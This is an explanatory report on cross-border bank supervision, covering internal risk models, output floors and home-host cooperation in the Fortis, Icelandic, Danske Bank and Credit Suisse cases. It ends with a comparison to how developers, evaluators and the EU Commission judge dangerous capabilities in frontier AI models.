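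For the same firm in the same year, the estimates of default probability that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical firm, with a default probability of 0.38%, that lowers the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%. Capital falls by a smaller percentage because, under the formula, it changes less than proportionally with default probability.

Banks also underestimated defaults in the approved portfolios. They estimated an average default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of loans defaulted each year. In the portfolios still awaiting approval, they estimated 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that the approved portfolios would have needed 76% more capital, or €34.7 billion, if banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates.

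The 2009 recession seems unlikely to explain this error. A model built on good years will underestimate defaults in a bad one, but the banks' other estimates covered the same recession and did not have the error. The approved models were also better at distinguishing firms that would default from those that would not, so supervisors had not simply approved the worst models first. A model can therefore rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's risk of default, and a supervisor impressed by the ranking may miss this.

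Incentives explain the pattern better. Banks underestimated risk most for low-risk firms, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital, and banks with less capital underestimated it more. Banks also charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Yet they did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio gained approval. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, but think the models became less reliable once capital depended on them.

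Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar link with capital in the United States. They used 15 banks' quarterly estimates for 14,870 syndicated loans, which several lenders share, from 2010 to 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate for a loan was from the median estimate of that loan's lenders. On average, one bank's default probabilities were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

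Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a reported default probability 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and those with ample capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. The link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, because more information about them is available to everyone and banks have less room for judgment.

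Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other and did not test whether the median estimate was right. Some of the banks were also still waiting for approval, so the results are better evidence about the incentives of banks that use models than about the quality of US approvals.

Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often disagreed substantially about the same loans, but only a few set default probabilities consistently high or low. Disagreements that go in both directions partly cancel out in a large portfolio. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, linked differences in default estimates to private information as well as to models and incentives. If one lender has learned that a borrower is about to lose its main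 customer, supervisors should not want it to copy other banks' estimates.

### What the EBA's annual comparison adds

The EBA compares the results of internal models across the EU every year. Its latest credit-risk exercise, EBA (2026), uses data from the end of 2024 and is more reassuring about the models' accuracy than the German study. On average, banks' estimated default probabilities were higher than the default rates of the previous ten years for every type of loan.

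But those ten years do not include the financial crisis, so they are a mild test. Default rates on most loans to households and small firms have also risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the banks' estimates. The EBA warned that the estimates for some of these portfolios might be becoming less cautious.

Models have become more alike in some respects. The range of banks' average default probabilities for companies, excluding the most extreme banks, narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points between 2015 and 2025. The middle half of the banks hardly changed, so the narrowing came mostly from banks outside that middle group. Estimates of loss given default show no clear trend.

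The remaining differences can be large. Even excluding the lowest and highest tenth of banks, average loss given default on residential mortgages ranged from about 10% to 29%. Required capital is proportional to this estimate, so a bank at the top of the range would need almost three times as much capital as one at the bottom with the same default probabilities.

Some of that gap reflects real differences in risk. A bank that lends 50% of a home's value should lose less when a borrower defaults than one that lends 90%, and a bank recovers more where courts work quickly. But the EBA could explain little of the variation with the data it had. For loans to companies, the size of the loan relative to its collateral accounted for only 15% of the variation in loss given default, and for mortgages the relationship was weaker still. Banks with more past defaults reported higher default probabilities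 on average, but the estimates from banks with few and many past defaults overlapped widely.

Modelling choices probably explain part of the rest. In one ECB example, a bank grew from 500 to 2,400 borrowers over seven years while its default rate fell from 5% to 2.3%. The correct method is to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks had instead divided all defaults by all borrowers, which gives 2.7% here because the later, better years count for more. In another example, the average default rate is 1.6% over 13 years that include a recession, but 0.8% over the last five.

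It is hard to separate the bank's choice from the supervisor's leniency, since a bank can use the five good years only if a supervisor accepts them. The EBA's best evidence comes from the supervisors of 87 banks, who judged whether unusual estimates were justified. In several portfolios, they considered 10% to 13% of the estimates unjustifiably low. The share they considered unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Supervisors may look harder for estimates that are too low, but one would also expect this imbalance if banks benefit from such estimates.

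Supervisors already knew about many of these weaknesses. Banks should have finished most of the repairs to their models by January 2022, but supervisors expected the models for some portfolios to comply fully only during 2026.

Comparison is easier for market risk because the EBA gives all banks the same test portfolios, which removes differences in what they own. In the latest exercise, covering 43 banks, EBA (2026) found that the basic loss estimates varied little by historical standards. Estimates for periods of market stress and for losses from defaults and downgrades varied more. Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified.

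### Limits that apply even to an approved model

Lawmakers responded to these weaknesses partly by giving models less influence. They ended the use of internal models for operational risk. The ECB had left those models out of its review because the Basel Committee had already decided against them.

The Basel Committee also stopped banks from estimating loss given default for some portfolios with few defaults, such as loans to large companies. Banks can still estimate how likely such a borrower is to default, but they must use a fixed value for the loss, which they had the least data to estimate.

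For other loans, the law sets input floors, which are minimum values that a bank must use if its model produces lower ones. Regulation (EU) 2024/1623, which introduced most of the reforms in EU law, raised the minimum default probability for most loans from 0.03% to 0.05%. A bank with no recorded defaults therefore cannot treat its borrowers as almost free of risk.

The change for mortgages lets banks use a lower average loss estimate than before. The old rules required loss given default to average at least 10% across a bank's residential mortgages, while the new rules require at least 5% on each loan. The EBA found that many banks' accounting estimates, which have no such minimum, were below 10%. If a bank could lower its average from 10% to 5%, its modelled risk weight would fall by half.

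The output floor limits this benefit. It applies to the final result, whatever inputs the bank used:

risk-weighted assets = the modelled amount or 72.5% of the standardised amount, whichever is higher

The percentage rises from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. The table shows the effect on the invented subsidiary in B if its €10 billion of mortgages were its only business. Without the floor, its model gives a requirement of €120 million, compared with €280 million under the standardised approach.

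| Year | Floor | Lowest possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | €140 million |
| 2026 | 55% | €154 million |
| 2027 | 60% | €168 million |
| 2028 | 65% | €182 million |
| 2029 | 70% | €196 million |
| From 2030 | 72.5% | €203 million |

In practice the effect could arrive more slowly, because the regulation temporarily lets banks use lower standardised weights for some mortgages and unrated companies when calculating the floor.

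The output floor protects against a model that is far too optimistic, even if every supervisor has overlooked the error, but it also discards some of the information in a good model. If the mortgages in B really are very safe, the subsidiary still needs €203 million, and it has less reason to prefer safe borrowers. The floor also does not correct a model that gives a risk weight of 30% when the right answer is 50%, if the standardised weight is 35%.

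### Whether the floor binds the group or each subsidiary

The floor raised the same question as the joint decision on a model: how much capital has to stay in the host country. A model may produce low capital requirements for one subsidiary and higher ones for the rest of the group. If the floor applied only to the group's total, the higher requirements elsewhere could offset the low ones at that subsidiary.

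Suppose the invented group has €80 billion of risk-weighted assets under its models and would have €105 billion under the standardised approach. The group's floor is 72.5% of €105 billion, or about €76 billion, which is below €80 billion and so has no effect. The subsidiary in B could keep its requirement of €120 million unless the floor also applied to the subsidiary, which would raise the requirement to €203 million.

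The arguments were much the same as those about who should make the final decision on a model. Supporters of a group floor did not want capital tied up in subsidiaries, and the Basel standards apply to the consolidated group. Host countries replied that the floor was meant to guard against bad models, and that it would be of little use to them if a subsidiary could rely on a bad model indefinitely.

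In October 2021 the Commission proposed applying the floor to the group and sharing any resulting increase among its parts in different countries. This would have helped some hosts, but not B in the example, because there would be no increase to share.

The Council favoured a floor at every level, and the final regulation largely follows that approach, applying the floor to individual banks as well as to the group. A member state may exempt a bank whose parent is in the same country, as long as the floor applies to the group's combined business there. B could therefore not exempt a subsidiary of a parent in A.

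Host countries therefore got most of what they wanted for cross-border subsidiaries. The home supervisor can still approve the 15% risk weight against B's wishes, but from 2030 the dispute would be over €77 million of capital in the subsidiary instead of €160 million. The drawback is that the same mortgages would be weighted at about 25% in the subsidiary's requirement and 15% in the group's, a kind of difference the joint procedure was partly meant to avoid.

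## How cooperation between supervisors broke down in crises

Supervisors who disagree about a model usually have months to resolve it, and the bank can keep using the standardised approach in the meantime. In a crisis they may have only a weekend, and their own taxpayers may have to pay for the outcome. Four cases since 2008 show how home and host authorities behaved under these conditions. None was a dispute over an internal model, so they are only indirect evidence about joint decisions. But they involved the same kinds of authorities, with the same mix of shared and conflicting interests.

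### Fortis, 2008

Fortis was a Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group with large subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Belgium's supervisor was the home supervisor because a Belgian company headed the group's banking business. In 2007 Fortis joined two other banks in buying parts of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and by the following summer investors doubted that it could pay for its share. In the last week of September 2008, institutional customers withdrew large deposits from Fortis and other banks stopped making it overnight loans. It had to borrow from the National Bank of Belgium, according to the Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010).

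The three governments first tried a shared rescue, agreeing on 28 September to invest €11.2 billion, though each would put its money into the Fortis bank in its own country. The withdrawals continued, and within a week the Dutch government bought the group's Dutch businesses outright, including its share of ABN AMRO, for €16.8 billion. Belgium raised its stake in the Belgian bank to 99% and agreed to sell three-quarters of it to BNP Paribas, which also took a majority of the Luxembourg bank. In December a Brussels court suspended the sale because Fortis's shareholders had not voted on it. The shareholders rejected it at first, and the parties completed a renegotiated version in May 2009.

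The split happened even though the Belgian and Dutch supervisors had shared information for years. The Basel Committee found that they assessed the situation differently and did not feel the same urgency. They also had no procedure for turning two assessments into one decision. Each government answered to its own taxpayers, and dividing the group let each control the part it was paying for.

The supervisors in A and B could likewise read the same default records and reach different conclusions about the mortgage model, but they would have a deadline and a rule about who decides. Approving a model also does not require a government to find billions within days, so the Fortis case is weak evidence of whether supervisors can agree in an ordinary year.

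Dexia, a bank formed from a Belgian and a French lender, got into trouble in the same weeks, but its governments kept cooperating. On 9 October 2008, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee its borrowing jointly. Belgium would pay 60.5% of any losses under the guarantee, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. This split roughly matched how much of Dexia belonged to public bodies and institutional investors in each country. The governments therefore already had a formula for dividing losses, and their own public bodies would have lost money if the bank had collapsed.

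The agreement delayed Dexia's failure but did not make the bank sound. Dexia failed in 2011 while four national authorities were supervising it, at a cost of €6 billion in public money (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2016, *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*).

### The Icelandic banks, 2008

Unlike Belgium and the Netherlands, which could afford to rescue their parts of Fortis, Iceland could not have rescued its banks. Kaupthing, the largest, had assets of €58.3 billion at the end of 2007, or about €185,000 for each of the country's roughly 315,000 inhabitants. It operated in 13 other jurisdictions and earned about 70% of its operating profit abroad. Much of its money came from savers in other countries, who opened Kaupthing Edge internet accounts for the high interest rates.

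The UK could act because Kaupthing owned a subsidiary there, which the British supervisor oversaw directly. When savers began to withdraw their money, the supervisor watched the subsidiary more closely. On 8 October it closed the subsidiary to new business and asked a court to put it into administration. The same day, the government transferred the Edge deposits to another bank, ING Direct, using money from the British deposit guarantee scheme and the Treasury.

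Germany's supervisor had to rely on what it heard from Iceland. On 8 October Kaupthing told it that €400 million was available for the German business, and the Icelandic supervisor said Kaupthing would give the German branch enough money to cover all deposits. The next day the Icelandic supervisor took control of Kaupthing, and the German supervisor stopped the branch's payments. Meanwhile, Iceland announced that it fully guaranteed deposits at home and that branches there would open as usual. The Icelandic officials may have believed their assurance when they gave it, but the German supervisor had no way to check it.

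Landsbanki, another Icelandic bank, had taken deposits through branches in the UK and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. Because these were branches, Iceland was responsible for overseeing the bank's solvency and guaranteeing the deposits, but its guarantee fund could not pay. The British and Dutch governments compensated most savers, and the UK froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. In 2013 the EFTA Court, which hears cases about Iceland's duties in the European Economic Area, held that the Icelandic state did not have to cover the fund's shortfall.

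Host countries could also hurt each other. Kaupthing's British subsidiary owned a bank on the Isle of Man that had lent about half of its money to its parent in London. When the UK closed the parent, more than £590 million of the island bank's assets were stuck there. The island bank owed some 10,000 depositors about £840 million. The island's government set aside up to £150 million, about a sixth of its published reserves, to compensate them. The Basel Committee concluded that host supervisors sometimes need to talk directly to each other as well as to the home supervisor.

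These cases weaken one argument for letting the home supervisor decide alone on a model. The argument depends on the home supervisor being able to judge the whole group, and on its country suffering if the judgment is wrong. The Basel Committee doubted that Iceland had the resources, and perhaps the supervisory capacity, for banks of that size. EU law gives the home supervisor the same final say over a model however large the group is relative to its home country.

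### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The Danish and Estonian supervisors had more time. Danske Bank acquired its Estonian business in 2007 and turned it from a subsidiary into a branch in 2008. The Danish supervisor was then responsible for the solvency of the whole bank and for how its management controlled risk, while the Estonian supervisor was responsible for making sure the branch followed anti-money-laundering rules. If the bank failed to notice a suspicious payment in Tallinn, each supervisor could therefore think the other was responsible, the Danish one because the payment fell under anti-money-laundering rules and the Estonian one because the bank's controls had failed.

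Most of the suspicious business at Danske Bank's Estonian branch came from customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states. A law firm that investigated the branch for the bank reported in 2018 that about €200 billion had passed through these customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015. It considered a large part of this money suspicious but did not find that all of it was illegal.

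The Estonian and Danish supervisors both had early warnings about Danske Bank's Estonian branch. In 2007 the Estonian supervisor criticised the branch after an inspection, and Russia's central bank sent a warning about the branch's customers through the Danish supervisor. In 2012 the Estonian supervisor raised its concerns with the Danish one, which asked Danske Bank about them and received a reassuring answer about the bank's controls. The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch again in 2014 and forced it to close its high-risk business with non-residents in 2015, as the law firm Willkie recounts in *European Banking authority says Estonian and Danish regulators did not violate EU law* (2019). The Estonian supervisor had the power to intervene throughout, but eight years passed between its first criticism and the closure.

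The European Commission asked the EBA to investigate both supervisors. According to a letter from the EBA, one of its panels proposed finding that each had breached several duties under EU banking and anti-money-laundering law between 2007 and 2014. The EBA's Board of Supervisors rejected the proposal on 16 April 2019. The next day, the EBA (2019) announced that it had closed the case but gave no reasons.

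The news agency Agence Europe reported the reasons from letters the EBA sent later. Some Board members saw shortcomings in the supervision but did not think they amounted to a breach. Many also thought the duties to supervise and cooperate were "not clear and unconditional" and so could not support a finding of breach. The Danish FSA's *Comment EBA investigation* called the events in Estonia very grave but argued that an action for breach of EU law was the wrong way to assess a case from 2007–2014.

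These are serious legal arguments, but supervisors were judging their peers. Only one member state supported the panel, according to Giegold, a German member of the European Parliament who cited confidential EBA documents. The voting record became public two years later, and Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* reported that both authorities under investigation had voted to reject the finding. Before the record came out, the Danish FSA had said, citing media reports, that the rejection was very clear and that neither vote was decisive. The FSA is probably right about the result, but its point hardly addresses the worry that the other members might one day need the same leniency.

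A supervisor that referred a dispute about a model to the EBA would face the same Board, but would be asking it to settle a future decision. Board members may find that easier than declaring that a colleague broke the law. The procedure for models also avoids much of the vagueness they complained about, because it states who must send what to whom and by when. Danish and Estonian officials had a general duty to cooperate, but there was no file that both had to sign.

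### Credit Suisse, 2023

After 2008, governments agreed that each large bank should have a plan for its own failure, prepared jointly by a crisis management group of authorities from the main countries concerned. The collapse of Credit Suisse was the first large test of this arrangement. The Financial Stability Board, which had written the standards for such plans, reviewed the collapse in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

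In October 2022 customers were withdrawing up to CHF 15 billion a day from Credit Suisse. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had already begun intensive meetings with the crisis management group that summer, and in November it brought in the US securities regulator and New York's banking supervisor. FINMA valued the bank twice to prepare for a bail-in, which cancels the shares and turns certain bonds into new shares. A full bail-in would have raised the bank's main capital ratio to about 44% of risk-weighted assets. The group received near-final drafts of the legal documents on Saturday 18 March 2023, and host authorities confirmed they were ready to support the plan.

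Switzerland did not use it. On Sunday 19 March UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse, and an emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares, although holders of its riskiest bonds lost about CHF 16 billion. The Swiss state offered to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion, and the central bank provided two new credit lines of up to CHF 100 billion each. UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, and by then Credit Suisse had repaid the state-backed loans.

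The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in would frighten markets already nervous after several US banks failed. But representatives of 13 large investors told the Financial Stability Board that most of the market had expected a bail-in. US officials also saw unresolved problems with a bail-in. Under US law, turning bonds into shares counts as a sale of securities, and a bank would struggle to produce the required disclosures over a weekend.

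The Financial Stability Board concluded that its framework was sound because it had given Switzerland a workable alternative. But the Board was reviewing its own standards, so it had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know whether the bail-in would have worked. There is stronger evidence that the authorities cooperated. The host authorities had the valuations and draft documents, helped to solve technical problems and knew that a merger was also under discussion. German officials had nothing comparable when Kaupthing failed.

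Cooperation was weaker outside the core group. The loss imposed on bondholders surprised investors elsewhere, and authorities in the UK, the EU and Hong Kong had to reassure them about similar bonds. The review recommended more contact with countries that a failure could affect indirectly, especially those where markets open first.

The Credit Suisse case resembles a model approval more closely than Fortis does, because the authorities had months to examine the same documents. But the hosts were supporting the home authority's plan and did not have to vote formally, and Switzerland was providing the public money. The case does not show how the hosts would have behaved if Switzerland had asked them to share the losses.

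### Why supervisors withhold information

D'Hulster's *Cross border banking supervision* explains why cooperation can work for years and then fail. It argues that home and host supervisors have different incentives to share information, and that these incentives conflict more as the bank weakens, unless the supervisors have agreed beforehand how to handle a failure and who will pay for it. Without that agreement, good practices in supervisory colleges are not enough when a bank is in trouble, because each authority has more to lose by being open.

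In the invented group, suppose A's supervisor learns that the parent is short of cash. If it tells B's supervisor, B may forbid the subsidiary to lend to the parent. That would protect depositors in B but could make the parent fail sooner. B's supervisor has a similar problem if it discovers heavy losses in the subsidiary, because the parent might abandon the subsidiary. In a good year either piece of news would be less dangerous, so both supervisors would probably share it.

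Dexia and Credit Suisse fit this account well. Dexia had a formula for sharing losses, and Credit Suisse had a plan under which investors would pay first. Kaupthing fits too, at least from the German side. Fortis fits only in part. There was no agreement about who would pay, but the Basel Committee said the two sides judged the available information differently, and it did not accuse either of hiding it. In Estonia, the bank was not close to failure and the two governments had no rescue bill to divide, so unclear responsibility explains that case better.

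*Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (Rønde and Holthausen, 2005) presents a mathematical model of two supervisors who must decide whether to close a multinational bank. Each has some information about the bank and cares only about its own country. They communicate through what economists call cheap talk, messages that either supervisor can send without penalty and the other cannot verify.

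A simpler example shows how this leads to mistakes. Suppose only country B's supervisor knows the condition of the group's loans there, and country A's supervisor decides whether to close the bank. The table gives each country's gain or loss from keeping the bank open instead of closing it.

| Loans in B | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +€100 million | +€50 million | +€150 million |
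| Weak | +€40 million | −€10 million | +€30 million |
| Bad | −€80 million | −€100 million | −€180 million |

If the loans are weak, the two countries together gain from keeping the bank open, but B does not. B's supervisor will therefore call the loans bad whether they are weak or bad. A's supervisor knows this. If both conditions are equally likely, A loses €20 million on average by keeping the bank open, so it closes the bank, even when the loans are only weak.

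Now suppose A would lose only €20 million if the loans were bad. It would gain €10 million on average by keeping the bank open, so it would ignore B's warning. If the loans really were bad, the two countries would together lose €120 million. The same unreliable message can therefore lead a supervisor to wrongly close a bank or wrongly keep one open.

Rønde and Holthausen found that decisions improve as the countries' interests become more alike, and that a supranational authority can do better even without information of its own, especially when interests differ widely. In the second version of the example, such an authority would count B's losses as well as A's. It would close the bank after B's warning and save the two countries €45 million on average, though it would still close some banks that were only weak.

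The Icelandic assurance to Germany comes close to cheap talk, since giving it required no sacrifice and the German supervisor could not verify it. Credit Suisse's host authorities were in a better position because they could examine actual valuations. Model approval is more like the Credit Suisse case. If B's supervisor says that the model underestimates losses, the others can check the bank's recovery data and read a reasoned report. But they cannot check some judgments, such as how B's courts would cope with a recession, so B's supervisor could still exaggerate those.

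### How banks react to closer supervision

A bank can also influence what its supervisors see and which supervisors it has. In Rønde and Holthausen's model, the bank invests in countries where doing so makes closure less likely. Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth (2019), in *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, found that replacing national supervisors with a single authority solves their coordination problem and lowers the public cost of a failure, provided the bank keeps the same structure.

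But the bank may turn a subsidiary into a branch, or a branch into a subsidiary, so that the new authority monitors it less. A parent must cover its branch's debts but can let a subsidiary fail, so the structure affects who bears a loss and how much a supervisor gains from looking for problems. In some cases, the bank's reaction leaves public costs higher than before the reform.

Danske Bank's change of structure in 2008 moved responsibility for its Estonian business's solvency to Denmark, which illustrates how much depends on legal form. But the change doesn't test the model, because no common supervisor had replaced the two national ones, and the bank may simply have been integrating a business it had just bought. The structures of Fortis and Kaupthing don't test it either, because they predated the reforms that the model is about.

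Joint decisions give a banking group an incentive to turn subsidiaries into branches. If the invented group did this in B, B's supervisor would lose its vote on the mortgage model. The group might also have other reasons, such as saving administrative costs, and nobody could easily tell which had mattered most.

*Supranational supervision* compares banks that came under the ECB when its supervisory system was created with banks that remained under local supervisors. The ECB's banks had to hold more capital than the others for lending to the same firm. Local supervisors had favoured larger banks, and the ECB removed this bias. However, the banks' risk models lost some information under central supervision. Joint decisions are meant to avoid that loss by having the host supervisor examine local data, but the study did not compare them with decisions by the ECB alone.

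### When countries cooperate, and whether it helps

Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, looked for wider patterns in agreements between supervisors from 93 countries. The working-paper version covers 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. By 2013, only 522 pairs, or 12%, had any agreement. The researchers ranked the agreements by how demanding they were and counted each pair under its most demanding one.

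| Strongest form of cooperation in 2013 | Pairs of countries |
|---|---|
| Agreement to share information and inspect banks | 142 |
| Supervisory college | 220 |
| Agreement on managing crises and failures | 51 |
| Common supervisor | 28 |
| Type unknown | 81 |

Countries were more likely to cooperate when a bank failure in one would do more harm in the other, and less likely when their economies and institutions differed more, since a common policy would then suit at least one of them badly. Limited cooperation is therefore not always a mistake. The euro area fits this pattern, because its members share a currency and have closely connected banks, and they also have a common supervisor.

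To measure the effect on banks, the researchers calculated how much of each group's foreign business was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with the home supervisor. They compared this with the bank's Z-score, a measure of its distance from insolvency:

Z-score = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / usual variation in return on assets

A bank with equity of 7% and a return of 1% that usually varies by 1 percentage point has a Z-score of 8, meaning its return would have to fall by eight times its usual variation to wipe out its equity. A typical increase in cooperation (one standard deviation) was associated with a Z-score 24% higher, or about 9.9 for this bank.

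The benefit was concentrated among the smaller cross-border banks. It came from less risky assets, while capital levels hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that supervisors gain most from working together when assessing how risky a bank's assets are, because outsiders find this hard to observe. That supports involving B's supervisor in judging a model of loans in B. The weaker result for the largest banks is less encouraging, since they are the most likely to use models in many countries.

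Countries that cooperate might have had safer banks anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers also predicted cooperation from how similarly countries voted at the United Nations, and the result held. However, they found no information for 880 pairs of countries and assumed these had no agreement. The data also end before the ECB became a supervisor and do not distinguish colleges that made joint decisions from those that only exchanged information.

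Closer cooperation between some supervisors can move risk to other countries. Beck (2025) summarises a later study of banking groups from 47 home countries between 1995 and 2019. The study found that when the home supervisor cooperated more closely with some of a group's host supervisors, the group's subsidiaries in other host countries lent more and became riskier. The effect was smaller where the supervisors in those other countries were strict or also cooperated with the rest. Those countries could also gain, because the extra lending went mostly to sound firms, which then invested more.

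Small hosts have trouble getting the attention they need. In 2017 UniCredit, an Italian bank, had 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its subsidiary there made up 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. Beck reports that small hosts often respond by keeping money inside the local subsidiary, which protects them but reduces the benefits of belonging to an international group. An earlier study he describes found that national supervisors intervened later when more of a bank's depositors and borrowers were abroad. Kaupthing fits that pattern, though Iceland's limited means would have restricted its options whenever it intervened.

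### What changed after 2008

Defenders of colleges can fairly object that Fortis and the Icelandic banks failed before EU law made colleges compulsory and created the EBA. Few authorities at the time had legal tools for dividing a failing bank's losses among its investors, which EU law has since provided.

Some of the new arrangements soon came under pressure. In 2012 the Vienna Initiative, a forum that includes home and host countries and international lenders, looked back on two years of stress tests and efforts to raise banks' capital. It credited the EBA and the colleges with "important strides" and noted that colleges had discussed plans even when their members had clear conflicts of interest. The praise was limited, since it introduced a list of remaining concerns, but supervisors did keep talking during a severe debt crisis in the euro area.

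The Credit Suisse case also supports the objection, though Switzerland is outside the EU. Regular preparation under the cooperation rules gave host authorities information that they had lacked in 2008. D'Hulster's argument still applies to the final choice, because the rules did not oblige Switzerland to follow the shared plan for who would pay, and it chose a different solution.

The response to Danske Bank came more slowly. In December 2019 the EBA and its sister agencies issued guidelines for separate anti-money-laundering colleges. Supervisors must set one up when authorities from at least three member states supervise the same bank for money laundering. A Danish bank whose only foreign branch was in Estonia would not get one, although its two supervisors must still cooperate. A college gives officials who find suspicious payments in one country a regular place to ask whether supervisors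 elsewhere see the same pattern.

Many of these colleges were slow to start. The guidelines allowed two years to set them up, and the pandemic began within months. Supervisors also had to create many colleges at once, often with few specialists and with members who had not worked together before. A mapping and a first meeting did not ensure that members would share concerns about a particular bank or act on them together, and the EBA has had to press supervisors to do both.

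The EU has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 high-risk financial groups that operate in several countries. National supervisors will remain responsible for the rest, so supervision of most cross-border banks will still depend on one authority passing on what it knows and another acting on it.

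## Who now decides whether an AI model has reached a dangerous capability

At the end of 2026, the company that built an AI model is usually the first to judge whether it has become dangerous, and often the only one. Some authorities test models, some can restrict them, and some make developers publish how they judge the danger. No law requires governments to decide together, and each authority can act without another country's agreement.

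A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or restrictions apply. A capability determination is an official finding on whether a model has reached one. Developers set most of the thresholds for specific abilities, so most findings about them are unofficial.

### How developers judge their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, set out their thresholds for dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says developers specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. Its example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological,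 radiological or nuclear weapons.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

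Developers usually begin with cheap automated tests, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work. If a model does well on them, the developer may run a trial with people. In one design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The developer measures how much access raises their success rate.

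Such a trial can be inconclusive. Suppose a developer recruits 20 novices for each group, and 4 succeed without the model and 9 with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, from 20% to 45%. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53 points. If the threshold were an increase of 20 points, the developer would not know whether the model had crossed it. A bank with few past defaults has the same difficulty estimating losses.

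In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. It did so because it could not rule this out.

The framework and its tests correspond to a bank's internal model. In both cases the company's own staff measure a risk, and a low result saves the company money. A bank can hold less capital, and a developer whose AI model stays under the threshold can release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. But a bank needs permission before it relies on its model, while a developer can generally act on its test results without permission.

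Outside evaluators check some of this work on terms that the developer accepts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning.

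Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Even with good access, the measurements are becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities a model needs for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

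### Who tests, who decides and what follows

| Authority | Who tests | Who decides | Legal effect | Who abroad is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The center, if the developer agrees | The developer | None | Partner institutes in joint tests |
| US agencies under the June 2026 order | National security agencies | The agencies, on whether a model is covered | None in the order itself | No public rule |
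| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | The developer | None | Partner institutes in joint tests |
| European Commission | The developer, though the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission | Safety duties, with fines and possible withdrawal | EU member states, and others through a public list |
| California, New York and Illinois | The developer | The developer, under its own framework | Duties to publish and report | Nobody, apart from what the developer publishes |

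The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release if their developers volunteer them. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models since 2024, and many of the other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a federal licensing system. The center can tell a developer that it has found a serious problem, but the developer does not have to delay the release.

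The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also depends on developers' consent and cannot block a release. Its influence comes from its expertise. When it finds a way around a model's safeguards before release, the developer has an obvious reason to fix the weakness.

The European Commission has much stronger formal powers. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or basic calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent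 scientists.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

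Member states advise the Commission through a board but have no vote on an individual model. The Commission therefore decides for 27 countries, much as the ECB does for the large banks it supervises. It classifies the model as a whole, and can do so without finding that the model could help anyone build a weapon. Developers still define the thresholds for particular abilities.

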